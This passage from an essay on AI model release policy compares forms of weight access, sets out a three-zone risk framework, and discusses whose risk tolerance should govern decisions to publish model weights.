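| Developer's own service | General use, at the developer's price | Research on model internals, private use, competition between hosts | Yes |
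| Structured access for approved researchers | Outside audits and research on internals | Private use, competition between hosts, research by people who are not approved | Yes |
| Downloads for approved users | Research and private use by those users | Use by everyone else | Only if every recipient cooperates |
| Unrestricted weights | All | None | No |

Letting approved users download the weights is the least secure of the restricted options. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers.

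None of the restricted options does much to spread power, because the developer still chooses who gets access and might turn away its harshest critics. Structured access is a better substitute for open weights when the goal is research, especially if developers still publish the small models that most researchers use.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI connects these forms of access to the level of risk. Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones:

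- In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. The risk must be broadly acceptable even for versions whose safeguards someone has removed.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions. The developer releases the model in stages, limits it to approved users, or offers it as a service while it considers publishing the weights.
- In the red zone, the model has crossed a line that the developer regards as unacceptable, such as a specified level of help with biological weapons. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

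If a developer discovers after publishing a model's weights that the model belongs in the red zone, the developer has to rely on others, such as hosting platforms and defenders, to limit the harm.

Developers choose a zone by considering what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and set no maximum probability, so two developers could agree on the 1-in-1,100 chance in the example and still put the release in different zones. Benefits matter when a developer chooses between forms of access, but they can't justify releasing a model in the red zone.

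A model may be tolerable in a country with good DNA screening and hospitals but not in one without them. Since people can download the weights anywhere and an epidemic can cross borders, a developer should focus most on the least prepared countries.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing the right form of access. Z.AI helped write the framework and judged its own model, so the example doesn't show that an independent reviewer would have made the same decision.

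### Whose risk tolerance should count

Tse and colleagues accept that people with different risk tolerances will reach different conclusions about the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says the answer depends partly on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. In most countries the developer makes the decision, and it receives much of the gain but would bear very little of the harm.

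Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to earn $500 million from a release. The most it can lose is its own value, so it breaks even at a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the release is worth $24.8 billion to society and a catastrophe would cost $21.9 trillion, society breaks even at a 0.11% chance. The company would accept almost nine times as much risk as society should, even if its managers were no more reckless than anyone else.

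When several developers can each publish a similar model, the least cautious one effectively decides for everyone. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek had published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks, though those benchmarks do not measure the risk of helping people make such weapons.

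If ten developers independently assess a dangerous model and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should set the limits because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives to protect the public. But regulators have biases too. They may be too cautious, because the public may blame them for an epidemic but will rarely notice savings that never happened. They may also be too lax if most of the victims would live abroad.

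People usually accept more risk when they choose it themselves. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, about a thousand times greater than the imposed risks it accepts. Buchak suggests that someone deciding for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. If r(q) = q² is reasonable, that principle would forbid the release in the example.

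A government can't ask 8.2 billion people for their consent, and if each had a veto, no developer could release anything. It can consult its own public, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did before it set safety goals for nuclear power plants in 1983. But people in countries with weak health systems and no large AI developers would not be consulted, although they might suffer many of the deaths. Some of them may also value open models more than Americans do, because they have fewer alternatives. No international body can yet set a limit that binds developers everywhere, so these people depend on the few governments that can regulate the leading developers.
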